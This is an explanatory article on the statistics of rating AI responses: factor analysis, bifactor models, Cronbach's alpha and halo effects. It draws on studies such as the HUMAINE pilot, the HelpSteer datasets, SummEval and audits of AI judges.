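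The researchers kept two factors. One concerns whether the system understands the user, and the other whether it does what the user wants. They argued that the smaller factors were unlikely to be stable or interpretable, which is plausible for a large pool of statements with overlapping meanings. They then kept only statements that loaded at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.20 on the other. This removed 56 statements for loading on both, so the finished questionnaire separates the two factors more cleanly than the original answers did.

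The methods can also give different answers when the sample is small. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies them to AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. With six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. That is enough for a second factor under the Kaiser criterion but not under parallel analysis, because the 95th percentile for random data was 1.92.

Researchers may also disagree about the number of factors because they have different goals. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) distinguish the number that is approximately correct from the number most likely to replicate in new data, and note that the two often differ. With a small sample, only one factor might replicate, even if people distinguish four qualities. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025), a review of methods, calls the decision very difficult and warns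 against overly simple rules.

### Confirmatory tests

So far the researcher has inferred the factors from the data, a method called exploratory factor analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which ratings load on which factors, estimates the loadings, and checks how closely the model reproduces the correlations between the ratings.

A model can fail this check only if there are more correlations than numbers to estimate. The difference is the model's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the data could contradict it. Three ratings have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings to estimate, so it has no degrees of freedom. It fits both of the earlier tables perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit whether harmlessness is a separate dimension. With four ratings the model has two degrees of freedom, and with seven it has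 14.

The value-alignment researchers tested their two factors on a new sample. Their final model had 13 statements and therefore 78 correlations. It estimated 13 loadings and one correlation between the factors, leaving 64 degrees of freedom. They reported four common indices of fit:

| Index | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | How much better the model fits than one in which nothing correlates | 0.969 |
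| TLI | The same, with a penalty for complexity | 0.962 |
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom | 0.058 |
| SRMR | The typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.047 |

The RMSEA is the square root of (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)), where χ² measures the total misfit, df is the degrees of freedom, and N is the number of respondents. A correct model's χ² averages about df, so the numerator is about zero. *Creation and Validation of the Brief Healthy Eating Habits Scale* uses customary cutoffs of at least 0.95 for the TLI and below 0.08 for the RMSEA.

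The two-factor model passes, but its fit is weaker evidence for two dimensions than it looks. The researchers removed two statements after seeing how they behaved in the new sample, so the test was not purely confirmatory. The two factors could also partly reflect wording, because all five statements left on the second factor are critical of the system ("led me away from what I wanted"), while the eight on the first are favourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which makes favourable statements correlate with one another and critical statements correlate with one another. The only favourable statement originally assigned to the second factor, about being able to influence the system, loaded at only 0.27 in the new sample and was one of the two removed.

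To find out whether one factor is enough, a researcher has to fit a one-factor model to the same data and compare its fit with that of models with more factors. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for an eight-question trust questionnaire. The RMSEA, for which lower values mean better fit, was 0.115 with one factor and 0.077 with two. Parallel analysis also suggested two factors, but other criteria suggested one. The researchers concluded that they couldn't determine the number from the data alone, and chose two because earlier theory separates trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling.

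### A general factor with smaller ones beside it

People might have an overall impression of a response that affects all their ratings and still make finer distinctions, so a set of ratings can have both a general dimension and narrower ones. A bifactor model represents this with a general factor, on which every rating loads, and group factors that each affect only some of the ratings. Each rating loads on at most one group factor, and in the standard version all the factors are uncorrelated.

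Suppose there are nine questions, three for each attribute, and each question loads 0.7 on the general factor and 0.3 on its group factor. The general factor then explains 0.7² = 49% of each question's variance, the group factor explains 0.3² = 9%, and the remaining 42% is unique to the question. Questions about the same attribute correlate at 0.58, and questions about different attributes correlate at 0.49.

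Explained common variance, or ECV, is the general factor's share of the variance that factors explain:

ECV = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

Omega hierarchical (ω_h) applies to the total score across all the questions. It is the share of that total's variance that comes from the general factor. When questions are added together, the loadings on a factor add up before we square them:

| Source of variance in the total | Calculation | Amount |
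|---|---|---|
| General factor | (9 × 0.7)² | 39.69 |
| Three group factors | 3 × (3 × 0.3)² | 2.43 |
| Unique parts | 9 × 0.42 | 3.78 |
| All sources | | 45.90 |

Omega hierarchical is 39.69 / 45.90, or 0.86. Omega total, which counts the general and group factors together, is 0.92. With ten questions per attribute and the same loadings, omega hierarchical would rise to 0.92 because the unique parts would largely cancel out, but ECV would stay at 84%. Omega hierarchical therefore depends on how many questions the researcher asks, as well as on how people form their judgments.

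The bifactor model needs more rated attributes than just helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Qiao and colleagues require at least three for every factor, and at least seven for a general factor that has group factors under it, because otherwise different loadings can produce the same correlations. PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, has exactly seven attributes.

The estimation method also matters. A common approach, the Schmid-Leiman transformation, lets the group factors correlate, then extracts a general factor from their correlations. Revelle and Zinbarg recommend it for estimating omega hierarchical in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the glb* (2009). Qiao and colleagues object that it forces the general and group loadings to be proportional within each group. If one harmlessness question has a general loading twice as large as its group loading, so must every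 other harmlessness question. Real ratings may not follow that pattern, and when they don't, the method can fail to find the correct structure.

Bifactor models also tend to fit better than rival models. *Evaluating bifactor models* reports that researchers usually show this better fit but don't examine indices such as omega. A model may fit best because it includes a general factor, even if that factor is weak. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher say it is well known that bifactor structures are chosen too often, and they examine whether ignoring clustering in the data could be a cause. Ratings of AI responses are usually clustered because each person rates several responses.

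### Why a high alpha isn't enough

The most familiar statistic for questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha. Researchers often report it as evidence that a set of questions belongs together. If all the questions have the same variance, it depends only on their number, k, and their average correlation, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha uses only the average correlation, so it can't show how the correlations are arranged. The table with correlations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average of 0.33 and an alpha of 0.6. Three ratings that all correlate at 0.33 with each other have the same alpha, although none of them stands apart.

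Alpha also rises with the number of questions. Suppose ten questions about helpfulness correlate 0.6 with one another, so do ten about harmlessness, and the two sets are unrelated. The average correlation among all 20 questions is 0.28, but alpha is 0.89, which most researchers would call high. Omega hierarchical is zero, since nothing affects all 20 questions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites a similar example with three independent dimensions, where going from six questions to 18 raises alpha from 0.28 to 0.64.

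In *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, Sijtsma (2008) built three artificial sets of six questions, with one, two and three factors respectively. All three have an alpha of 0.533. Revelle and Zinbarg estimated omega hierarchical at 0.53 for the one-factor set and about zero for the other two.

Alpha and ECV can diverge on real questionnaires too. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) analysed answers from 263 Lithuanian employees. An 18-question scale of attitudes to change at work had an alpha of 0.92, but the general factor explained only 67% of the common variance. A scale of work performance had an alpha of 0.72, and the general factor explained 45%.

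### When is a set of ratings "essentially one-dimensional"?

Strictly speaking, the nine-question example has four dimensions, one general and three specific, but many psychometricians would still call it essentially one-dimensional. Revelle and Zinbarg distinguish two properties that people often confuse: whether a test measures only one latent variable, and whether all its questions share a latent variable. They consider the first ideal but unrealistic when a subject has related parts that people can tell apart. In such cases, they recommend aiming for a general factor.

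Convention determines how strong the general factor has to be. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that researchers sometimes treat an ECV above 0.7 as enough. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* also requires an omega hierarchical of at least 0.80, and calls both figures heuristics rather than decision rules. The healthy-eating researchers accepted an omega hierarchical of 0.638 as support for a single total score. The nine-question example would meet all of these standards.

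*The Bifactor Structure of the Emotion Expression Scale for Children* adds another guideline, based on the share of correlations that involve questions from different groups. Only the general factor contributes to those correlations, which make up 27 of the 36 (75%) in the nine-question example. When this share and ECV are both above 70%, a one-factor model should give only slightly biased loadings. This is a good reason to use the simpler model to estimate the general factor, but the group factors may still matter.

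Whether the smaller dimensions matter depends on what the scores are for. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, which concerns language tests, argues that researchers should consider the practical effect of reporting one score or several, as well as fit and theory. Bernaards, in *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients*, similarly describes the omega coefficients as aids to thinking. If the general factor explains 84% of the common variance, a single score may be enough to tell a developer which of two assistants people rate more highly on average. It may not be enough for finding harmful responses, even when the statistics are accurate.

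Correlations describe the bulk of the data and can hide rare exceptions. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness correlate 0.8 across 990 responses. Another ten responses give excellent help with something dangerous, so they score two standard deviations above average for helpfulness and two below for harmlessness. Adding them only lowers the correlation to 0.73. A factor analysis would still find a strong common factor, and a score based on it would place those ten responses near the average.

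## What do factor analyses of people's ratings find?

Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, runs a comparison of AI models called HUMAINE. Its researchers ran a pilot study and used factor analysis to choose which attributes to ask people about. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the pilot in an appendix to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*.

### The HUMAINE pilot

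The researchers recruited 514 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person did six everyday tasks with AI models: following up on a job application, planning a week's meals, planning a European trip, learning about day trading, thinking of gifts, and deciding what to buy. They used a different model for each task, in random order. The six models, which included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, date from 2024 and early 2025.

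The questionnaire had 30 ratings. Seven covered broad categories such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, and each category had three narrower ratings. For helpfulness, these were effectiveness, comprehensiveness and usefulness. The last two ratings covered speed and repeat use.

Four eigenvalues exceeded 1, so the Kaiser criterion gave four factors. The researchers then tried three, four and five factors, with a rotation that lets factors correlate. The versions with three and five factors produced Heywood cases, in which the factors appear to explain more than 100% of a rating's variance, leaving an impossible negative variance for the rating's unique part. The four-factor version was more stable.

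This is weak support for four factors. Petrova and colleagues interpret the Heywood cases as a sign of too many factors or of problematic ratings. But if three factors were too many, four would be too, so the problem with the three-factor model probably wasn't that it had too many factors.

### What a correlation above 1 means

The researchers also ran a confirmatory analysis with five factors chosen in advance: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Some of the estimated correlations between these factors were above 1, including the one between task effectiveness and reasoning (1.006).

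No two real variables can correlate above 1. The estimate can, because the software never observes the factors and has to work backwards from the ratings. If each rating loads on only one factor, then for two ratings on different factors:

correlation between ratings = first loading × correlation between factors × second loading

If every loading is 0.9, two ratings of task effectiveness correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a rating of effectiveness and a rating of reasoning correlate at 0.815, the correlation between the two factors must be 0.815 / 0.81, or 1.006. A value above 1 here means that ratings of supposedly different qualities correlate slightly more strongly than ratings of the same quality do.

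The five-factor model therefore failed. The true correlation between effectiveness and reasoning might be a little below 1, with sampling error making up the difference, but people's ratings would still barely distinguish the two. The effectiveness and reasoning ratings should probably be one group, though this doesn't mean that all 30 ratings reflect one factor.

The researchers settled on four attributes, which cover 28 of the 30 ratings. If the ratings within each attribute have equal variances, we can work out their average correlation from Cronbach's alpha:

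| Attribute | Ratings | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

Trust and safety was somewhat distinct from the rest, though it still correlated with general performance. Task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness seemed to form a single construct. That suggests three attributes, but the final list has four because it keeps adaptiveness separate from task performance. Petrova and colleagues say they wanted to balance the evidence against conceptual detail. They give no fit indices for the final four attributes and no correlations between them.

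### What the pilot leaves open

The appendix reports neither parallel analysis nor a bifactor model. Parallel analysis would have been a better guide than the Kaiser criterion for choosing the number of factors, and a bifactor model would have been more informative still. The 30 ratings were ample to fit one, and it could have estimated how much of the common variance came from an overall impression, which the high alphas don't show.

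The researchers also don't describe any adjustment for repeated ratings. If everybody finished, 514 people produced 3,084 sets of ratings, six per person. Suppose a response's helpfulness is unrelated to its ethics, but half the variance in each rating comes from how generously each person rates. If we pool all the sets, the two ratings will correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would then find a common factor that describes the people rather than the responses.

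The researchers also used a statistical model to turn their data into estimates for the whole US population. They don't say whether the factor analysis used these estimates or the raw ratings. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual ratings do, because individual quirks cancel out, so the choice could affect how distinct the attributes look.

The pilot provides little evidence about harmlessness or honesty in particular. It combined honesty, empathy and fairness in a single rating. It included ratings for ethical alignment and bias, but none for whether a response could help someone do harm, and responses such as meal plans and gift lists offer few opportunities for that. HUMAINE nevertheless adopted the four attributes for its main study of 23,404 people. Prolific was still using them in June 2026, and the project covered 51 models by then.

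### When one attribute nearly matches the overall rating

A much larger set of ratings comes from HelpSteer, a series of public datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. For the first, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people rate 37,120 responses, all from one model. The raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) present in *HelpSteer2*, has 21,362 responses from a wider range of mostly stronger models, and about 1,000 raters. The other four attributes correlated with helpfulness as follows:

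| Attribute | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

This shows how closely one attribute can track an overall judgment, though it isn't a factor analysis, which would need all ten correlations among the five attributes. In the first dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution is significant. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, but it adds almost nothing to the variance that correctness explains.

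The HelpSteer2 ratings aren't enough to conclude that approval is one-dimensional and that the dimension is correctness. The dataset's guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and say that a correct response covers everything the prompt requires, so a response that does exactly what the user wanted will score well on both almost by definition. The same people also rated both attributes, which leaves room for a halo effect. Safety was rated pass or fail and isn't one of the five attributes in the dataset.

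People may care about length despite the low figures for verbosity, because verbosity ratings describe how long a response is rather than how good it is. If people like medium-length responses best and mark down both very short and very long ones, length matters a great deal, but its correlation with helpfulness can still be zero.

### Why coherence seemed to matter less

Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 between the two datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models in HelpSteer2, which almost always write coherently. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. Statisticians call this range restriction. When a quality varies less in a sample, it correlates less with everything else, even if people care about it as much as before.

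We can check the explanation by splitting the correlation into parts. A correlation equals the slope (how many points of helpfulness go with one extra point of coherence) times the standard deviation of coherence, divided by the standard deviation of helpfulness:

HelpSteer: 0.807 × 0.770 / 0.979 = 0.635

HelpSteer2: 0.974 × 0.649 / 1.270 = 0.498

The slope rose from about 0.8 points of helpfulness per point of coherence in the first dataset to nearly a full point in the second. The correlation still fell because coherence varied less and helpfulness varied more, and the second change had the larger effect. Range restriction therefore explains only part of the drop. The newer responses also differed more in correctness, whose standard deviation rose from 0.99 to 1.27, and this helps explain why correctness became an even better predictor.

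The rating process changed too. HelpSteer had one rater per response, whereas HelpSteer2 had at least three and kept the three ratings that agreed most. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all ratings. Less noisy ratings generally correlate more strongly, so some of the rise for correctness may come from better measurement.

So a factor analysis can miss a quality when every model has become good at it. If all the responses are coherent, the answers to several questions about coherence will differ mostly because of noise, and no coherence factor will emerge, even though an incoherent response would still get a terrible rating.

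### From ratings to choices

Later HelpSteer releases focus on choices between responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published choices from raters who had just scored both responses on the five attributes. The direction and strength of the choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. They may have noticed differences in helpfulness too small for a five-point scale to record, or they may have cared about something else.

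In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to 40,476 comparisons of responses from 17 models. They don't report correlations between attributes, but they searched the raters' written reasons for words associated with each attribute. They found words about coherence in 49.5% of the reasons, correctness in 49.4% and verbosity in 31.2%. Raters thus mentioned coherence as often as correctness, even though coherence predicted helpfulness much less well in HelpSteer2. The word search is crude, and the guidelines count clarity and formatting as part of coherence, but people who compare two responses side by side can also notice differences that hardly affect a rating out of 4.

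The guidelines for this dataset also told raters how to combine the attributes. Raters were supposed to decide which response they preferred, and by how much, based first on overall helpfulness and then on correctness, usually without giving length any direct weight. If a single score predicts their choices well, that is partly because they followed these instructions. The researchers also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so these data can't show how people weigh helpfulness against harm.

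### Studies that found several factors, and one that didn't

Some specialised questionnaires appear to show more dimensions. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven doctors completed 779 evaluations of AI-written summaries of patients' medical notes. The paper reports four factors: organisation, clarity, accuracy and utility.

The factor analysis used only 118 observations of eight attributes. The first four eigenvalues were 2.65, 1.16, 0.99 and 0.90, so the Kaiser criterion would keep two factors. Random data of the same size would have a second eigenvalue of about 1.25 on average, so parallel analysis would probably keep just one.

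Two of the four factors are also little more than single ratings. "Comprehensible" loads at 0.99 on the second factor and "accurate" at 0.98 on the third, and no other attribute loads above 0.2 on either. The model fits well, but with only two degrees of freedom it was unlikely to fit badly. Its RMSEA is 0.05, but the confidence interval extends to 0.198, far above the usual cutoff.

The clinical study also shows range restriction in its ratings of comprehensibility. The researchers wanted summaries that ranged from bad to good, so they told the models to make particular mistakes. Even so, no summary got the lowest mark for comprehensibility, and the median mark was the highest possible. The doctors agreed less about comprehensibility than about any other attribute. Its separate factor may therefore reflect noise as much as a distinct quality.

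In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied AI feedback on computer science assignments. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on 16 attributes, including tone, specificity and three kinds of factual or logical error. The Kaiser criterion gave four factors, but Qian and colleagues used five because the scree plot levelled off after the fifth and because they wanted to compare the human labels with a language model's, for which the same criterion gave six.

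Their clearest factor combined two kinds of error, misreading the student's work and contradicting known facts. Both had loadings above 0.89. But the human labellers could consult another AI system's verdicts on these errors, so this factor may not reflect human judgment alone. The researchers checked the stability of the five factors only on the language model's labels. Clarity ratings again varied little because nearly all the feedback was clear.

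Ten of the 16 attributes were yes-or-no labels, and the correlation between two such labels is limited when one is more common than the other. For example, if one error appears in 10% of responses and another in 50%, their correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if the first never occurs without the second. Ordinary factor analysis can therefore put attributes with the same cause on different factors because some are more common than others.

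*Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool* found the opposite. Twenty-seven reviewers rated ChatGPT's answers to 30 medical questions for accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. One factor explained 51.1% of the variance across 792 assessments. Usefulness had the highest loading, 0.86, and sources the lowest, 0.45, so the factor explains only about 20% of the variance in the ratings of sources. Like the HUMAINE participants, each reviewer rated many responses, so the common factor could partly reflect how generous each reviewer was.

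### How the questions and responses shape the count

These studies found between one and five factors, but the counts depend partly on which ratings each study collected. If a factor needs at least three ratings, the six questions about ChatGPT's medical answers could yield no more than two factors, and the eight attributes of the clinical summaries couldn't reliably support four. The HUMAINE questionnaire had enough ratings to detect many more, but it included groups of near-synonyms such as helpfulness, effectiveness and usefulness. Ratings of near-synonyms are bound to correlate, and adding more of them strengthens their common factor even though we learn nothing new about people's values.

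How the rated qualities are defined matters just as much. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, but the loadings in the clinical study imply a correlation of at most about 0.2 between accuracy and usefulness. These results needn't conflict, because HelpSteer2's "correctness" includes completeness, while the doctors rated accuracy and thoroughness separately. An accurate summary isn't useful if it leaves out what the doctor needs.

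The choice of responses can also affect how strongly ratings of different attributes correlate. In the clinical study, GPT-4o received random mixtures of good and bad instructions, so a summary might be well organised but inaccurate, which makes the attributes easier to distinguish. The two weaker models received only bad instructions, which tends to lower all the ratings together. A different mix of models could have changed the number of factors even if the doctors' standards had stayed the same.

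The number of factors isn't arbitrary, though. People repeatedly failed to separate closely related kinds of competence, such as effectiveness and reasoning, while trust, factual errors and the quality of sources each showed some independence in at least one study. It's reasonable to expect a strong general factor and some narrower ones. But none of these studies both used prompts that invited harmful help and asked several questions about it, so their results don't show whether harmlessness would be one of the narrower factors.

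Suppose people answer three questions about harmlessness after conversations about meal plans and gifts. Hardly any response is harmful, so real differences between responses contribute a variance of only 0.05 to each rating, while noise contributes 0.45. The three ratings correlate at 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and their largest eigenvalue is 1.2. If researchers add requests for dangerous information, which some models answer and others refuse, real differences might contribute 1.8 while noise stays at 0.45. The correlation then rises to 1.8 / 2.25 = 0.8 and the eigenvalue to 2.6. A factor analysis would probably miss harmlessness in the first set of conversations and easily detect it in the second, even though the same people applied the same standards.

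## Do correlated ratings reflect the responses or a halo effect?

A strong general factor can come from the responses or from the people who rate them. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could, and he concluded that the officers' overall opinion of each man had influenced every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that also covers cases where one quality, such as a confident tone, affects ratings of another, such as accuracy.

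### Three sources of correlation

Ratings of helpfulness, clarity and accuracy may rise and fall together because good responses are good in many ways, since a more capable model tends to write more clearly and make fewer mistakes. Raters may also form an overall impression of each response and let it influence every rating. Or some raters may score everything high and others everything low. In the HUMAINE pilot, each participant gave all 30 ratings, so all three causes could have contributed to the high correlations.

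A simple model shows how to tell them apart. Suppose each rating is a sum of four parts:

rating = quality + generosity + impression + noise

Quality is how good the response really is on the attribute in question. Generosity is a constant that one rater adds to everything, and the impression is one rater's overall reaction to one response. Let quality have a variance of 1 and the other parts 0.5 each, and suppose the true qualities on two attributes correlate at only 0.3. The ratings then correlate as follows:

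| Ratings compared | Raw | After subtracting each rater's average |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, different attributes | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Different raters, different attributes | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Different raters, same attribute | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Subtracting each rater's average removes differences in how generously raters score. The gap that remains between the first two rows, 0.40 against 0.15, is the halo effect. Dividing 0.15 by 0.50 gives the true correlation of 0.3.

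Generosity cancels out in pairwise comparisons, but a halo can affect them, since it favours one response over the other.

The calculation assumes that raters' impressions are independent. If every rater is swayed by the same confident tone, the 0.15 rises to 0.40 and the 0.50 rises to 0.75, so their ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.53. A halo that all raters share therefore looks just like a real correlation between qualities, and adding more raters doesn't help distinguish the two.

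### When different experts rate the same summaries

The comparison in the table is a small version of the multitrait-multimethod design, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and looks at all the correlations. In the table, the traits are attributes and the methods are raters. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), measurements of one trait should correlate strongly across methods, and more strongly than measurements of different traits do. If different traits correlate unusually strongly when measured by the same method, the method is probably responsible.

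Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied the design to SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated 1,700 news summaries by 17 models. The experts scored coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the source article. The correlations below are Kendall's τ, which measures how far two sets of ratings agree on order:

| Attributes compared | Same expert | Different experts |
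|---|---|---|
| Coherence with coherence | | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Relevance with relevance | | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Coherence with relevance | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Coherence with consistency | 0.09 to 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.57 |

Ratings of coherence and relevance correlate nearly as strongly with each other as each does with itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating a single characteristic, and recommend reviewing the guidelines. But the correlation averages 0.67 when the same expert gives both ratings and 0.65 when two different experts do, so the private impressions of individual experts can't explain much of it. Either the models that wrote coherent summaries also chose relevant content, or all three experts were swayed in the same way.

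Fluency was less distinct. The first expert's fluency ratings agreed more closely with the second expert's relevance ratings (0.74) than with either colleague's fluency ratings (0.53 and 0.63). Consistency was the most distinct of the four qualities, which shows that experts can tell some qualities apart even when they rate them together.

These correlations appear to compare the models' average scores rather than the scores of individual summaries. Averaging over a hundred summaries largely cancels out an expert's reaction to any one of them, so this design could detect an expert's lasting bias towards a model but would probably miss a halo effect that varies from summary to summary.

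### What remains after a rater model

Another method is to predict every rating from a model with no halo in it and look for patterns in the errors. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) sets out for language-model evaluation. In its simplest form:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the chance that a rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the work, α is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. A residual is the difference between an actual rating and the model's prediction. If a rater's scores for one piece of work are unexpectedly high on every criterion, the residuals rise together. Residual halo is the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria.

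*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) used this method to audit twelve language models as markers of student essays. On 977 Brazilian essays, each scored on five competencies, the models' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The harshest model marked 219 points lower than the most lenient on a 1,000-point scale, and differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in total scores.

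The figure of 0.264 is hard to interpret without a human one to compare it with. Sunkavalli first compared it with the residual halo of trained human raters on two sets of English essays, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. That made the AI judges look somewhat worse. He then had eleven of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everybody's scores:

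| | Eleven AI judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. The human raters' scores had not changed, but their residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Sunkavalli considers the first comparison superseded and the question unresolved.

The rise is less surprising given that the rater model has to estimate each essay's quality from the ratings themselves. With only two raters, each rater's impression makes up half of the consensus, so much of it disappears from the residuals. Suppose there are four criteria, and impressions and noise have equal variance. Residual halo would be 0.50 if we knew the true quality, 0.27 if we estimated it by averaging two raters, and 0.47 if we averaged thirteen.

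The larger figure isn't necessarily right, though. Eleven of the thirteen raters were AI models, so the consensus was mostly theirs. If a human saw merit in an essay where the models didn't, the human would score it unexpectedly high on several criteria, and the calculation would count this as halo even if the human was right.

A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of a halo effect. When six of the AI judges scored each competency in a separate request, instead of all five at once, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so roughly half of the correlation came from scoring the competencies together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an AI judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. *Decision Models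 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason.

The audit is about student essays, and its human figures come from trained raters. These figures don't measure how large the halo effect is when ordinary people rate a chatbot's answers.

### Changing one quality at a time

Experiments can detect a halo that all raters share. If researchers change one quality and ratings of an unrelated quality also change, the correlation can't be entirely due to good responses being good in many ways.

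Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran several such tests on models of that time, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. Separate groups of crowdworkers looked for errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive each response was. In one test, people saw a response that the model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked it as less relevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though they had been told to judge factuality regardless of the request. The halo effect didn't extend to every quality, since their ratings of repetition, refusals and formatting got no worse.

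In the best-known test, hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses for factual errors themselves, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
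| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, too few to establish that assertive responses contained more errors than cautious ones. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. Besides differing in tone, cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported more.

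People may have trusted the confident responses or not bothered to check them. *Style Over Substance* (2023) also found weak fact-checking. Crowdworkers gave similar scores to answers with various deliberate factual errors, while experts' scores varied more.

In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness ratings, even though different people rated each. A halo effect within individual raters can't explain that correlation. It could come from a preference for confident writing that most people share, or from a real tendency for better answers to sound more confident.

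The researchers also asked the people who had looked for errors to score overall quality. These scores almost always correlated more strongly with the reported errors than the separate group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues call this priming. But some of the difference is reasonable, because a person who has just found a mistake has good reason to mark the response down, while someone in the other group may have missed it.

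A brief search found no direct replication of the assertiveness test with newer models. The closest recent evidence is an experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026). Each of 162 people read a description of one of six models that overstated how good it was, understated it, or was accurate, and then used the model for three tasks. Before starting the tasks, people who read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. They also rated its usefulness and ease of use higher, at 4.21 out of 5 against 3.96. The gaps narrowed but didn't close after people had used the model, although the description made no difference to the quality of the finished work.

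So one piece of information with no bearing on a model's output can raise several ratings together, but this halo effect is too small to account for correlations of 0.8. If the two ratings were otherwise unrelated, mixing equal numbers of people from the two groups would give them a correlation of only about 0.07 before anybody had used the model.

### Matching criteria, unpredictable verdicts

The strongest claims that separate criteria collapse into one come from studies of AI judges. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. An AI judge compares each model's response with a baseline model's response to the same prompt. In the study, four AI judges compared the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

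The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. We might therefore expect the criteria to predict the overall verdict very well, but they left much of its variance unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variance in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% to 90% |

These figures already allow for curved relationships and for interactions between criteria.

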